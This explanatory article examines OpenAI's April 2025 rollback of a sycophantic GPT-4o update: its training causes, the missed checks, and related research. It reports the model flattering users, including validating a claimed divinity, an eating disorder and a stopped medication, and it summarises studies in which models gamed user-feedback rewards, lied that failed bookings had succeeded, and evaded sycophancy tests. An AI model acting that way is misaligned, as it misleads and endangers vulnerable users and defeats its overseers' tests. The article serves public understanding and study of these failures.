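# The GPT-4o sycophancy rollback of April 2025: how users caught what OpenAI's tests had missed

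## What happened to ChatGPT in the last week of April 2025?

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the default AI model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users. It praised absurd business plans, encouraged a user who claimed to be a god and, according to one person, applauded their decision to stop taking medication. Many users complained on social media over the weekend. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on Monday 28 April, four days after the first users had received it, and published a long account of what had gone wrong on 2 May.

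ChatGPT answers messages in ordinary language. OpenAI released it in late 2022, and by April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using it each week. Many treated it as a better search engine. A growing number asked it about their own lives, and OpenAI later said it had seen much less of this a year earlier.

ChatGPT's answers come from a language model, a neural network that has learned from a great deal of text to predict what comes next. GPT-4o was the default model from May 2024 until GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025. In April 2025, users got GPT-4o unless they picked one of six other models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the postmortem of 2 May, reports five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since its launch, each of which involved new training. The model's name in the app stayed the same throughout,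 and OpenAI sometimes gave little explanation of what had changed. In the August 2024 entry of its *Model Release Notes*, the company said it would like to tell users exactly how the responses had changed, but that describing such changes still required research.

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what pleases them at the expense of what is true or good for them. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, quotes a narrower definition from a Stanford paper, under which models "sacrifice truthfulness for user agreement". That definition fits a chatbot that drops a correct answer as soon as the user objects, but it fits the April update less well, because much of the trouble was encouragement, and a sentence like "I am so proud of you" contains no factual error. Alongside plain flattery, OpenAI listed validating doubts, fueling anger and urging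 impulsive actions. The April update increased a tendency that already existed. María Victoria Carro, a researcher at the University of Buenos Aires, told CNN (2025) that all current models showed some degree of it.

A model that has only learned to predict text makes a poor assistant, so it needs *post-training*, the further training that shapes how it behaves in conversation. OpenAI's engineers first train the model on examples of ideal responses, some written by people and some by other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, one or more *reward signals* score them, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A reward signal can reflect, for example, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe or whether users like it.

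OpenAI publishes the *Model Spec*, a description of the behavior it is training its models for. The version in force that week, dated 11 April, explicitly ruled out sycophancy. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*, quotes the passage: the assistant "exists to help the user, not flatter them", and when someone asks for criticism of their work, it should be a firm sounding board and not "a sponge that doles out praise". But these rules are targets that training can miss, and OpenAI acknowledges in the *Model Spec* (2025) that its released models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

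Developers can also steer a model more quickly with a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that they place before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. It is ordinary text that the model processes together with whatever the user types. Under the Model Spec of April 2025, OpenAI's own system messages took priority over any instruction from a user.

### The release and the weekend

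OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. That day Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced on X that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". The release notes listed better timing in saving memories (facts about a user that ChatGPT carries from one conversation to the next), better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds" that would make the model more proactive. Neowin (2025) reported that OpenAI gave no new benchmark scores because, the company said, the improvements were hard to quantify. OpenAI later conceded that it had expected a fairly subtle update and had told users too little in the release notes.

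Users noticed the change anyway. Over the weekend, a participant in *What Is Wrong With GPT4o?*, a thread on OpenAI's own forum, collected the titles of the top Reddit posts from the previous twelve hours. One was "Is ChatGPT love bombing me?" In another, a user called the new version the most misaligned model ever released, and in a third, a user reported that the model had treated them as a prophet sent by God in fewer than six messages. One participant in the forum thread disagreed, finding the model much the same after the update, only chattier. Another defended the new replies with ChatGPT-generated posts, including one that described the praise as "a calibrated reaction", until others asked for the spam to stop. One writer wanted OpenAI to fix the model first thing on Monday morning.

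People with large followings joined in. VentureBeat (2025) reported on 28 April that Emmett Shear, who had run OpenAI for 72 hours during the board crisis of November 2023, had called the behavior dangerous, and that Clement Delangue, head of the AI company Hugging Face, had warned about manipulation. The author Tim Urban gave the model some chapters of a manuscript and wrote that its feedback made him feel like Mark Twain.

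### What the model wrote

Many of the exchanges that circulated were deliberate tests. People had noticed the flattery and wanted to see how far it went.

Some of these were jokes about business. One user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. A Reddit user submitted a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick". The programmer Simon Willison, in *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”*, reproduces part of the answer, which called the plan "genius" and "performance art disguised as a gag gift". The poster said ChatGPT also recommended investing $30,000 in it. Matt Shumer tested GPT-4o with worse and worse business ideas. A participant in the forum thread *Asking GPT-4o to judge increasingly terrible business ideas* thought that Shumer had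 needed four tries to get an objection.

One user told ChatGPT that they had saved a toaster at the cost of three cows and two cats. The scenario was a version of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a person must decide whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. ChatGPT replied that the choice showed what the user valued: "That's not 'wrong' — it's just revealing." CNN describes the scenario as clearly made up.

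GPT-4o also validated religious claims. Nolan describes a screenshot in which a user said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet". The reply began "That's incredibly powerful" and credited the user with claiming "not just connection to God but identity as God". It isn't known whether this user was sincere. Slashdot's *After Reddit Thread on 'ChatGPT-Induced Psychosis', OpenAI Rolls Back GPT4o Update* quotes a *Rolling Stone* article that says someone on X demonstrated how easily GPT-4o would validate the statement "Today I realized I am a prophet". That sounds like a test, and it may be the same conversation Nolan describes.

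The most serious exchanges concerned health. One user pretended to have an eating disorder, said they embraced hunger pangs and dizziness, and asked for affirmations to celebrate this, which ChatGPT supplied. One read "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew," according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which cites Bloomberg.

Two exchanges about medication circulated that week, and they are easy to confuse. In one, which the X account @AISafetyMemes posted and VentureBeat calls an example prompt, the user claimed to have stopped taking medication and left their family, because the family "made the radio signals come through the walls". ChatGPT thanked the user for their trust, added "good for you" and praised them for taking control of their life. A follow-up article by VentureBeat (2025), published after the rollback, states that this user was pretending. In the other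 exchange, which most news reports repeated, a user wrote that they had stopped their "meds" and gone through a spiritual awakening, and ChatGPT answered, "I am so proud of you. And — I honor your journey." This one comes from a Reddit user's own account. *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* (Gerken) reports that OpenAI declined to comment on it, so there is no public confirmation that the person had really stopped treatment.

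There are fewer accounts on record from people who weren't testing anything, and they tend to be milder. Goldman, a reporter at *Fortune*, had been asking ChatGPT for feedback on outlines, and it called the material "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer". Goldman writes of enjoying the praise until wondering whether ChatGPT would ever call an idea second-rate. A Reddit user described a friend who took relationship troubles to ChatGPT, which kept saying that every negative thought was correct and that the couple should break up.

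These exchanges show what the updated model was capable of writing, but they can't show how often it wrote such things, because people post the replies that shock or amuse them. A screenshot can also leave out earlier messages and stored memories that helped to produce the answer. Some of the exchanges were staged, but the model's replies depended only on the text it was given, so a person in a real crisis who typed the same words could have received a similar reply. There is also evidence of a general shift beyond the screenshots, since OpenAI itself agreed that the update had made the model "noticeably more sycophantic".

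### The prompt and the rollback

OpenAI spent Friday evening and the weekend watching early usage and feedback. On Sunday 27 April, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025), Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". He said fixes would follow, some that day and some during the week. By then, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, the company had decided to abandon the new version, which staff called HH, and go back to one from late March called GG.

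The first fix, a change to the system prompt, went out late that night. OpenAI did not publish its system prompts, so the wording is known only because a hacker who goes by Pliny the Liberator got the model to reveal them. Willison compared the old and new texts. The old one told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences over the course of a conversation, and added, "Try to match the user’s vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." The new one replaced those lines with an instruction to engage "warmly yet honestly", to be direct and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

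OpenAI confirmed that the old prompt's line about matching the user's vibe had not caused the flattery, and other observers reported that the line had been in the prompt long before the flattery became a problem. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, had suggested on Monday that the old wording was to blame, posting that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had since "found an antidote". Willison believed this at first. The new prompt was a stopgap while the company replaced the model, and McLaughlin had promised only that GPT-4o "should be slightly better" for the moment.

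The replacement began on Monday 28 April, while the ChatGPT teams gathered in an improvised war room at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and took about 24 hours. It was slower than changing the system prompt, which only requires someone to edit a few sentences that the software puts in front of conversations, and leaves the model itself unchanged. The April update, as the AI researcher Lambert (2025) points out in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, was a new set of weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts and that determine what it writes. To undo it, OpenAI had to replace those weights with the March ones for a product with hundreds of millions of users. Nobody had to train anything, since the March version already existed. OpenAI says it took the day to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

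The slower repair was necessary because a prompt can only partly correct habits that come from training. Joanne Jang, who led the team responsible for ChatGPT's behavior, took questions on Reddit just after the rollback. Jang explained there that system prompts can shape tone, but VentureBeat reports that Jang considered them too blunt for something as delicate as disagreeing gracefully. More worryingly, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman that a developer who instructs a model not to be sycophantic may end up teaching it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious".

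On Tuesday 29 April, Altman announced that the rollback was complete for free users and said he hoped it would reach paying users later that day. ChatGPT was back on the March version, though Altman's complaint about "the last couple of" updates seems to have covered that version too. Lambert says the whole episode lasted about three and a half days.

OpenAI published a short first explanation that same Tuesday. The company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which made the model's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous", and it promised better tests and more user control over ChatGPT's personality. Willison found this "relatively thin" and much preferred the postmortem of Friday 2 May, which he compared to the reports that engineers write after a service outage. In it, OpenAI described how it trains and checks its models, and disclosed that some of its own testers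 had felt before the launch that something was slightly off. It blamed the flattery on several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers.

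## How did training make the model more flattering?

According to OpenAI, GPT-4o became more flattering because the company changed several parts of its training at once, and together those changes shifted what the training rewarded.

Each update starts from a base model, which has had no post-training. The model is first trained on examples of ideal replies, which is called *supervised fine-tuning*, and then through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's explanation mostly concerns the second stage. Suppose the prompt is the plan for a soggy cereal cafe, and the model writes one reply calling the idea brilliant and another asking who would pay for it. Training scores both replies, makes replies like the higher-scoring one slightly more likely, and then moves on to another prompt. If flattering replies score slightly better on average, the model gradually becomes more flattering, even if nobody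 asks for flattery.

The reward signals often disagree about a reply, so their relative weighting, as OpenAI points out, shapes the behavior that comes out of training. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum:

total reward = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + …

OpenAI hasn't said whether it uses a plain sum, but any method of combining the signals has to handle cases where they conflict. The skeptical reply about the cafe might score higher on correctness but lower on how much the user likes it. The weight given to each signal then determines which reply training favors.

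### The thumbs signal

For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong with an answer, but OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback can also favor agreeable replies. The update also included other changes, such as better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes all these changes together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

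OpenAI has not said what the primary signal measures. The primary signal's influence could have shrunk because the thumbs signal gave flattering replies higher scores, which offset part of the advantage the primary signal gave honest ones. It could also have shrunk if the weights have to add up to a fixed total, because any new signal then leaves less weight for the old ones, even if it scores flattering and honest replies the same.

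Lambert has tried to infer, from outside OpenAI, how the company turned users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into a training signal. A standard *reward model*, a second model trained to score replies, learns from pairs of answers in which a person has picked the better one. Users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a single answer, so OpenAI seems to have trained a reward model to predict that rating. Lambert thinks this model was too easy to *over-optimize* against, meaning that GPT-4o could keep raising its score without improving its answers. He adds that reinforcement learning with several rewards always increases the simplest one. That is too strong as a general law, and OpenAI has confirmed none of these details, but warm praise is plausibly an easier way to earn a thumbs-up than a better answer.

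ChatGPT users who click thumbs up or thumbs down are judging replies to their own questions, while paid raters can judge replies to questions somebody else asked. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who suspects that sycophancy results when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answer. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback), Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that a person who holds a mistaken belief will tend to ask questions that contain it and then prefer the answer that repeats it, while an independent rater may not share the mistake. If they are right, thumbs data is about the worst case, because the prompter and the labeler are always the same person.

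The role of memory is less clear. OpenAI was training the model to make better use of ChatGPT's memory feature. The company wrote that this feature makes sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. Stored facts about a user's beliefs and interests probably give the model more to agree with. Lambert points out that this is hard to test, since engineers would have to invent a range of users with different histories and run the model on each. Willison, who was already very suspicious of the new feature, took OpenAI's statement to mean only that memory may have contributed. OpenAI did not explain how fresher data might have made the model more flattering.

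The New York Times gave a simpler account seven months later. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, teams at OpenAI examined what went into HH, the withdrawn version, and "discovered the culprit": training had given too much weight to the exchanges that users liked. This fits the thumbs signal well but differs in emphasis from the postmortem, in which OpenAI blamed several changes that had each looked good alone, rather than too much weight on one factor.

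OpenAI's two statements about its thumbs-up and thumbs-down data don't quite match. On 29 April, OpenAI described the data as something it routinely used to teach its models, but three days later it called theignal "additional". Willison was surprised that this seemed to be the first time the company had used the clicks in this way, after collecting them for a couple of years. The statements could both be true, for instance if OpenAI had earlier used the clicks to choose training examples and only began using them as a reward in April. OpenAI has not explained the discrepancy.

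### How changes can pass separately and fail together

Several changes can each look harmless and still produce an obvious failure when combined. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how.

Suppose the model can give only two replies to a prompt, one honest and one flattering. Let *d* be the honest reply's total reward minus the flattering reply's. After training, the odds of the honest reply against the flattering one are exp(*d*/0.1), where exp is the exponential function.

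Shapira and colleagues take this form from the standard theory, in which this kind of training aims to earn as much reward as possible without moving too far from the original model. In the ideal solution, each reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(β × reward), where β measures how strongly training favors reward. The example assumes that the two replies were equally likely at first and that β is 10.

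Now suppose engineers have three changes in mind, and each would take 0.15 off the honest reply's lead.

| Changes included | Honest reply's lead, *d* | Odds, honest to flattering | How often the model flatters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 55 to 1 | 1.8% |
| One | 0.25 | 12 to 1 | 7.6% |
| Two | 0.10 | 2.7 to 1 | 27% |
| Three | −0.05 | 0.6 to 1 | 62% |

An engineer who tests three changes separately sees each raise the rate of flattery by about six percentage points. Adding those rises to the starting rate gives a forecast of 19%. The actual rate with all three changes combined is 62%, because the first change uses up margin the model can spare, while the third comes when hardly any is left. OpenAI's engineers also tested many small adjustments separately, then combined them into one model and evaluated that.

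The example shows that OpenAI's account is possible, but not that it is true, because a single change that took 0.45 off the lead would also result in 62%, and that would be closer to the New York Times version. To tell the two apart, OpenAI would have to retrain the model several times, leaving out a different change each time, and measure how much the flattery decreases. It has never published such a test or the weights of its reward signals before or after the update.

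The diagnosis is therefore fairly weak as evidence, though it comes from the people best placed to make it. OpenAI says it added the thumbs signal, and we have no reason to doubt that. The signal probably did much of the damage, since both OpenAI and the employees who spoke to the Times point to user feedback. How much the other changes contributed is close to a guess. OpenAI called all this an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". Its statement that each change had looked beneficial alone is also weaker evidence than it seems, because its release process had no test for sycophancy, so a change could have made the model much more flattering and still looked beneficial.

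### What researchers had already found

The general risk was well known by then. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic, a rival AI company, measured sycophancy in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. In the test, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks the model to choose between two positions on a question in politics, philosophy or language research. Perez's team measured how often the model picked the position that suited the user, and found that large models tended to do so.

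*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this work as finding that large models already agreed with users before any training on human feedback, and that this training neither added to the tendency nor removed it. The work therefore doesn't quite show that human feedback causes sycophancy, though people often cite it as proof. A later rerun on OpenAI's base models found little or no sycophancy, so the earlier result may depend on the model.

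The case against human feedback rests more on *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave warmer feedback on the same poem or argument when the user said they had written it or liked it. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27%, with the largest drop in Meta's LLaMA 2.

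Sharma's team then looked for the cause in the training data. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from an Anthropic dataset, in which people had chosen the better reply in each pair, on 23 features such as truthfulness and empathy. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected people's choices. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors. But people also favored truthful replies, and no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

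Training can turn a six-point preference into a large change in behavior. Suppose people pick the agreeable reply 56% of the time when all else is equal. The usual formula for reward models converts that into a reward lead of about 0.24, the natural logarithm of 56/44. With the invented β of 10 from the example above, that lead raises the odds of the model giving the agreeable reply from even to 11 to 1.

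The reward model that Anthropic used for Claude 2 sometimes scored agreement with the user above the truth. Sharma's team tested it on 266 common misconceptions, each with a persuasive reply that agreed with the user and truthful replies that did not. The agreeable reply scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that came with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeable reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored lower 45% of the time. Optimizing for these scores had mixed effects. Some kinds of sycophancy grew during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, while some kinds shrank in a separate experiment that used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began.

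The closest warning about training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings came five months before the April update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Meta model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on such ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the simulated users told a chatbot therapist about an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded it for supporting them. In another, the chatbot tried to book a trip with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see.

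The model had gone through safety training and mostly behaved well at the start. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging drug use and claiming that failed bookings had gone through. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement, while the rest rewarded good advice. The model learned to distinguish the two groups by their character descriptions, and gave harmful encouragement to the 2% and sound advice to everyone else.

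Standard tests mostly missed this. Scores on the sycophancy tests from Sharma's team often didn't change, even when every simulated user had rewarded bad behavior, and in the 2% case the trained model scored no differently from the original. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful behavior. When another model filtered out harmful conversations before training, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but began talking users out of their trips.

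Williams and colleagues simulated these users and wrote their reactions to reward manipulation. They accept that most real users would not react this way, but their argument requires only a small minority who would, and a model that can recognize them. The April update was a cruder failure. It flattered even people who were looking for flattery to mock, and a model that had learned to hold back with them would have produced far fewer screenshots.

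### Evidence since the rollback

The best public parallel to OpenAI's thumbs signal comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages would get a heart, or "Love reaction", from the user. Only about one message in a thousand gets one. They combined this reward with two others, for helpfulness and safety, and unlike OpenAI they published the weight given to each reward. Across the three models they trained, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while Love had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so this was not quite the weighted sum described above. They then tested the models on real users, with at least a million prompts for each.

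With the signal weighted at 0.1, Love reactions rose by 9.7% over the model trained without it, and the helpfulness score fell by about 4%. At 0.3, Love reactions rose by 28% and the helpfulness score fell by about 16%. The replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Love reactions grew most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Users tend to leave a Love reaction at the end of a conversation, and the reward model had learned this pattern, so the chatbot began to say goodbye even when users weren't ending the conversation. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%.

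Han and colleagues' results make OpenAI's diagnosis more believable, because a signal from users' clicks changed a chatbot's personality and made it somewhat less helpful, even at less than half the weight of the main reward. They explain that the more training effort goes into earning hearts from users, the less is left for the other goals, which is close to what OpenAI says happened to its primary signal. They also found that their reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones. They measured cheerfulness and hearts, but did not test whether the chatbot endorsed bad plans.

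Shapira and colleagues checked whether ordinary reward models have the same bias. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's first one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When the researchers used the reward model to pick the best of several replies, having more replies to choose from increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others. Whether sycophancy rises or falls therefore depends on which kind of reply the reward model prefers for a given prompt, which a developer could in principle measure before training starts.

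*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) questions how much of a model's sycophancy comes from this stage. The study ran three sycophancy tests, including the one Perez's team designed, on three small open models whose developers had released a copy after every stage of training. Training on preferences between replies raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Most of the sycophancy was already there by the end of supervised fine-tuning. The third test is the closest to the April complaints, because it measures whether a model emotionally validates people who ask for personal advice. On that test, the big jump came during fine-tuning in all three models.

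This result doesn't refute OpenAI's explanation. Yang and colleagues asked where most sycophancy comes from, while OpenAI had to explain why one version of GPT-4o was worse than the previous one. None of the three open models learned from the clicks of live users. But the result does suggest that models can also learn to flatter from their fine-tuning data, which OpenAI's explanation leaves out. Existing models write some of the ideal replies that OpenAI uses for fine-tuning, and if those models already flatter, a new version can learn to do the same before any reward signal is used. Yang and colleagues raise this concern about their own findings, since larger commercial models had written much of the fine-tuning data for the open ones.

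The source of sycophancy also seems to depend on which kind is measured. Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models from five families. When a prompt contained a claim such as "I think the answer is B", even the base models shifted toward it, and they shifted further when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But base models rarely dropped a correct answer when the user objected without giving a reason, and every version with further training did so more often than its base model.

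Preference training can also add sycophancy that barely shows in the training data. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) examines OLMo 3, one of the models that Yang's team studied. Other researchers had reported that its sycophancy rose significantly during preference training, but automated judges and probes of the model's internal activity found very little sycophancy in the training replies. The suspected cause is that the developers paired preferred replies from a large model with rejected replies from a small one, and the large model was more than ten times as sycophantic. OLMo 3 may have learned this difference even though hardly any single reply showed it. If so, an OpenAI engineer could have read the data behind each of the April changes and found nothing wrong.

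## Why did the checks before release not stop the update?

Training data that makes a model sycophantic can seem harmless, so a developer has to look for the problem in the finished model. OpenAI's postmortem says the finished model went through offline evaluations, hands-on testing by staff, safety evaluations and a trial on live users. Only the hands-on testing produced a warning, and under the rules at the time, such a warning did not block a launch.

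### What each check measured

An *offline evaluation* runs a model on a fixed set of prompts, without live users. OpenAI had many of these, covering mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and describes the scores as a proxy for how useful a model will be. For the April update the scores "generally looked good", including those on tests of behavior. Earlier in the process, engineers had made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes, and only the handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety went further, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. But none of the tests measured sycophancy, and flattery might even raise a model's score on a test of chat performance if the grader likes warm replies.

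OpenAI had a written standard to test against. Under its Model Spec, quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), the factual parts of an answer "should not differ based on how the user's question is phrased". That is nearly a test already, and the *Tech Brief* points to two public collections of sycophancy tests, one from Anthropic and one from the study by Sharma's team. OpenAI had started work on its own tests but had not finished them. It was also researching emotional reliance and *mirroring*, a model's habit of imitating the user, but that research was not part of the release process either.

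Some AI experts told Hill and Valentino-DeVries they were astounded that OpenAI had no sycophancy test, given that Anthropic had built one in 2022. Steven Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, agrees that the company should have had one. But in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025), he also questions what such a test would have shown. His doubt is fair, because the models that Williams and colleagues trained scored normally on standard sycophancy tests while encouraging drug use. The April model was probably easier to catch, since it flattered people so freely.

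*Safety evaluations* could block a launch. OpenAI says these tests were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user", such as someone who wants help with an attack. In a typical test, the model receives a dangerous request and has to refuse it. A user with no malicious intent who says they have stopped taking their medication hasn't requested anything dangerous, and a reply that congratulates them contains no forbidden information, but it can still endanger them.

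OpenAI also tested how its models answered questions about suicide and health, which are closer to the April exchanges. The postmortem does not give the results, but the update presumably passed. It may have passed because the test prompts were questions, while the users in the screenshots announced a decision and waited for approval. OpenAI has not published the prompts, so this is a guess.

OpenAI also tested for hallucination (confident false statements) and deception, but it used those tests more to track progress over time than to block a launch. If the company had finished a sycophancy test by April, it might have used it the same way, in which case a bad score would not have required engineers to stop the release.

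*Red teaming* means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. OpenAI had staff and outsiders do this, but only for frontier models, the most capable ones, and for products that opened up risky new uses. It also checked potentially frontier models for severe dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. GPT-4o was almost a year old and OpenAI expected the update to be subtle, so the April version probably went through neither process, although the postmortem doesn't say so. After the release, users in effect did their own red teaming over the weekend by inventing absurd business plans.

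Georgetown Law describes the episode as part of a wider retreat from safety testing. On 10 April the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources it spent on such tests. Five days later the company revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, and dropped mass manipulation from the risks it assesses before a release. These changes explain little about this update, although their timing is suggestive. The tests for severe risks probably didn't apply to it, and spending longer on tests that don't measure sycophancy would not have changed the result. More time for hands-on testing might have helped.

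OpenAI calls its hands-on testing a *vibe check*. Experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well spend a significant amount of time talking to each new model and judge whether it seems helpful and respectful. This testing is meant to catch problems that automated tests and user trials miss, and in April it did, when testers sensed that something was slightly off. However, OpenAI apparently had no rule for what to do when the testers' opinion contradicted the quantitative results. It committed to blocking launches on such judgments only after the rollback.

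In the *A/B test*, a small number of users got the new version while others kept the old one. OpenAI compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use, and the new version did well. OpenAI doesn't list the A/B test among the checks that can block a release, but it probably wouldn't have released a version that users disliked.

The A/B test measured almost the same thing that training had rewarded. OpenAI had just added a reward for replies that earn a thumbs-up, so a rise in thumbs-up ratings showed mainly that the training had worked. The side-by-side preferences have the same weakness. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reprints a Wall Street Journal report on how the company had trained GPT-4o since its first version. ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day, and engineers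 trained the model on a distillation of their choices. OpenAI called the method LUPO internally, for "local user preference optimization". Similar comparisons also produced an internal measure called the "win rate". One person who worked on the model explained that if you train it to share the users' preferences, "you can stick it into your algorithm and max out the score".

OpenAI therefore had many checks, but some were not independent of each other. The A/B test was badly suited to exposing a model that had learned to please users, though it would have exposed one that they found slow, rude or useless.

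### How HH won

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the April update. He had come to OpenAI from consumer technology companies and had pushed it to measure how people used the product. In early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm to track usage by the hour, day, week and month. Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was "controversial at the time", because researchers had cared more about impressive demonstrations. By April 2025 the share of people who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success.

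OpenAI ran A/B tests on the handful of remaining candidates. According to four employees, users preferred the replies from HH, the version OpenAI later withdrew, and were more likely to return to it daily.

Choosing the candidate users like most adds to whatever flattery training has already produced. If there are five candidates, and differences in flattery account for half of the variation in how much users like them, the most popular one will on average be about 0.8 standard deviations more flattering than the typical candidate, even if nobody involved wants flattery. OpenAI hasn't said how much its candidates differed, so the real effect could have been smaller or larger.

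Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then reviewed HH and found that it felt off. The model pushed too hard to keep the conversation going and validated the user in over-the-top language. The team had no general objection to friendliness, since over the years it had helped turn a prudent, robotic chatbot into a warm one.

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and that it went ahead because the trial users had responded well. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give the same account, writing that "performance metrics won out over vibes." Nobody has said publicly who made the decision. Georgetown Law listed that among its open questions in July 2025, along with what scores the update achieved and what scores it needed.

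OpenAI had a precedent for trusting users over other evidence. Before GPT-4o first came out in 2024, versions trained heavily on user preferences had shown little improvement on the company's internal tests of science and reasoning. OpenAI then put an anonymous version on LM Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' answers and pick the better one, and it did far better than anyone had expected. A Wall Street Journal article that To Vima republished in February 2026 reports that people inside OpenAI credited GPT-4o with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025. Engineers who had seen this could reasonably believe that users noticed qualities the internal tests missed. Some staff had warned that relying too much on signals from users could make the model unsafe, according to the report that Low reprints, but the engineers kept using them for later updates.

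Observers disagree about how much the wish to keep users coming back contributed to the failure. Lambert wrote a week after the rollback that a surprising number of respected people in AI thought OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose. He disagreed and called it a simple error in training and evaluation. From his conversations with people who train model behavior at several companies, he concluded that they weren't thinking about user retention at all. Later reporting makes that hard to accept for OpenAI as a whole, since the return rate was one of the measures on which HH won. It may still be true of the people who do the training, because a company can select for retention at the last step even if nobody thinks about it earlier. No public evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI intended to make the model flattering.

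### Had anyone called it sycophancy?

The two main accounts differ on how clearly staff had identified the problem before the launch. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing", because some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. By its account, the company overrode these less specific concerns. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that specialists in Model Behavior had already identified sycophancy as a problem and created an internal Slack channel to discuss it.

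Both accounts could be true. A chat channel is not a formal test result, so it may be accurate in a narrow sense that sycophancy wasn't "explicitly flagged as part of" the testing. OpenAI also acknowledges in the postmortem that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and the channel may have been one place they did so. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't say when the team opened it, but they mention it between the team's verdict on HH and the launch, which implies that it existed before the launch. The complaint about tone and style may also have been a vaguer version of the complaint about over-the-top validation.

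OpenAI wrote its account within a week, with fresh memories and access to every message. It also had a motive to make the warning sound vague, because ignoring a vague warning is easier to forgive. But in the same account, OpenAI admits that it had no deployment test for sycophancy and that launching was "the wrong call", which is more than it would have conceded if it were only defending itself.

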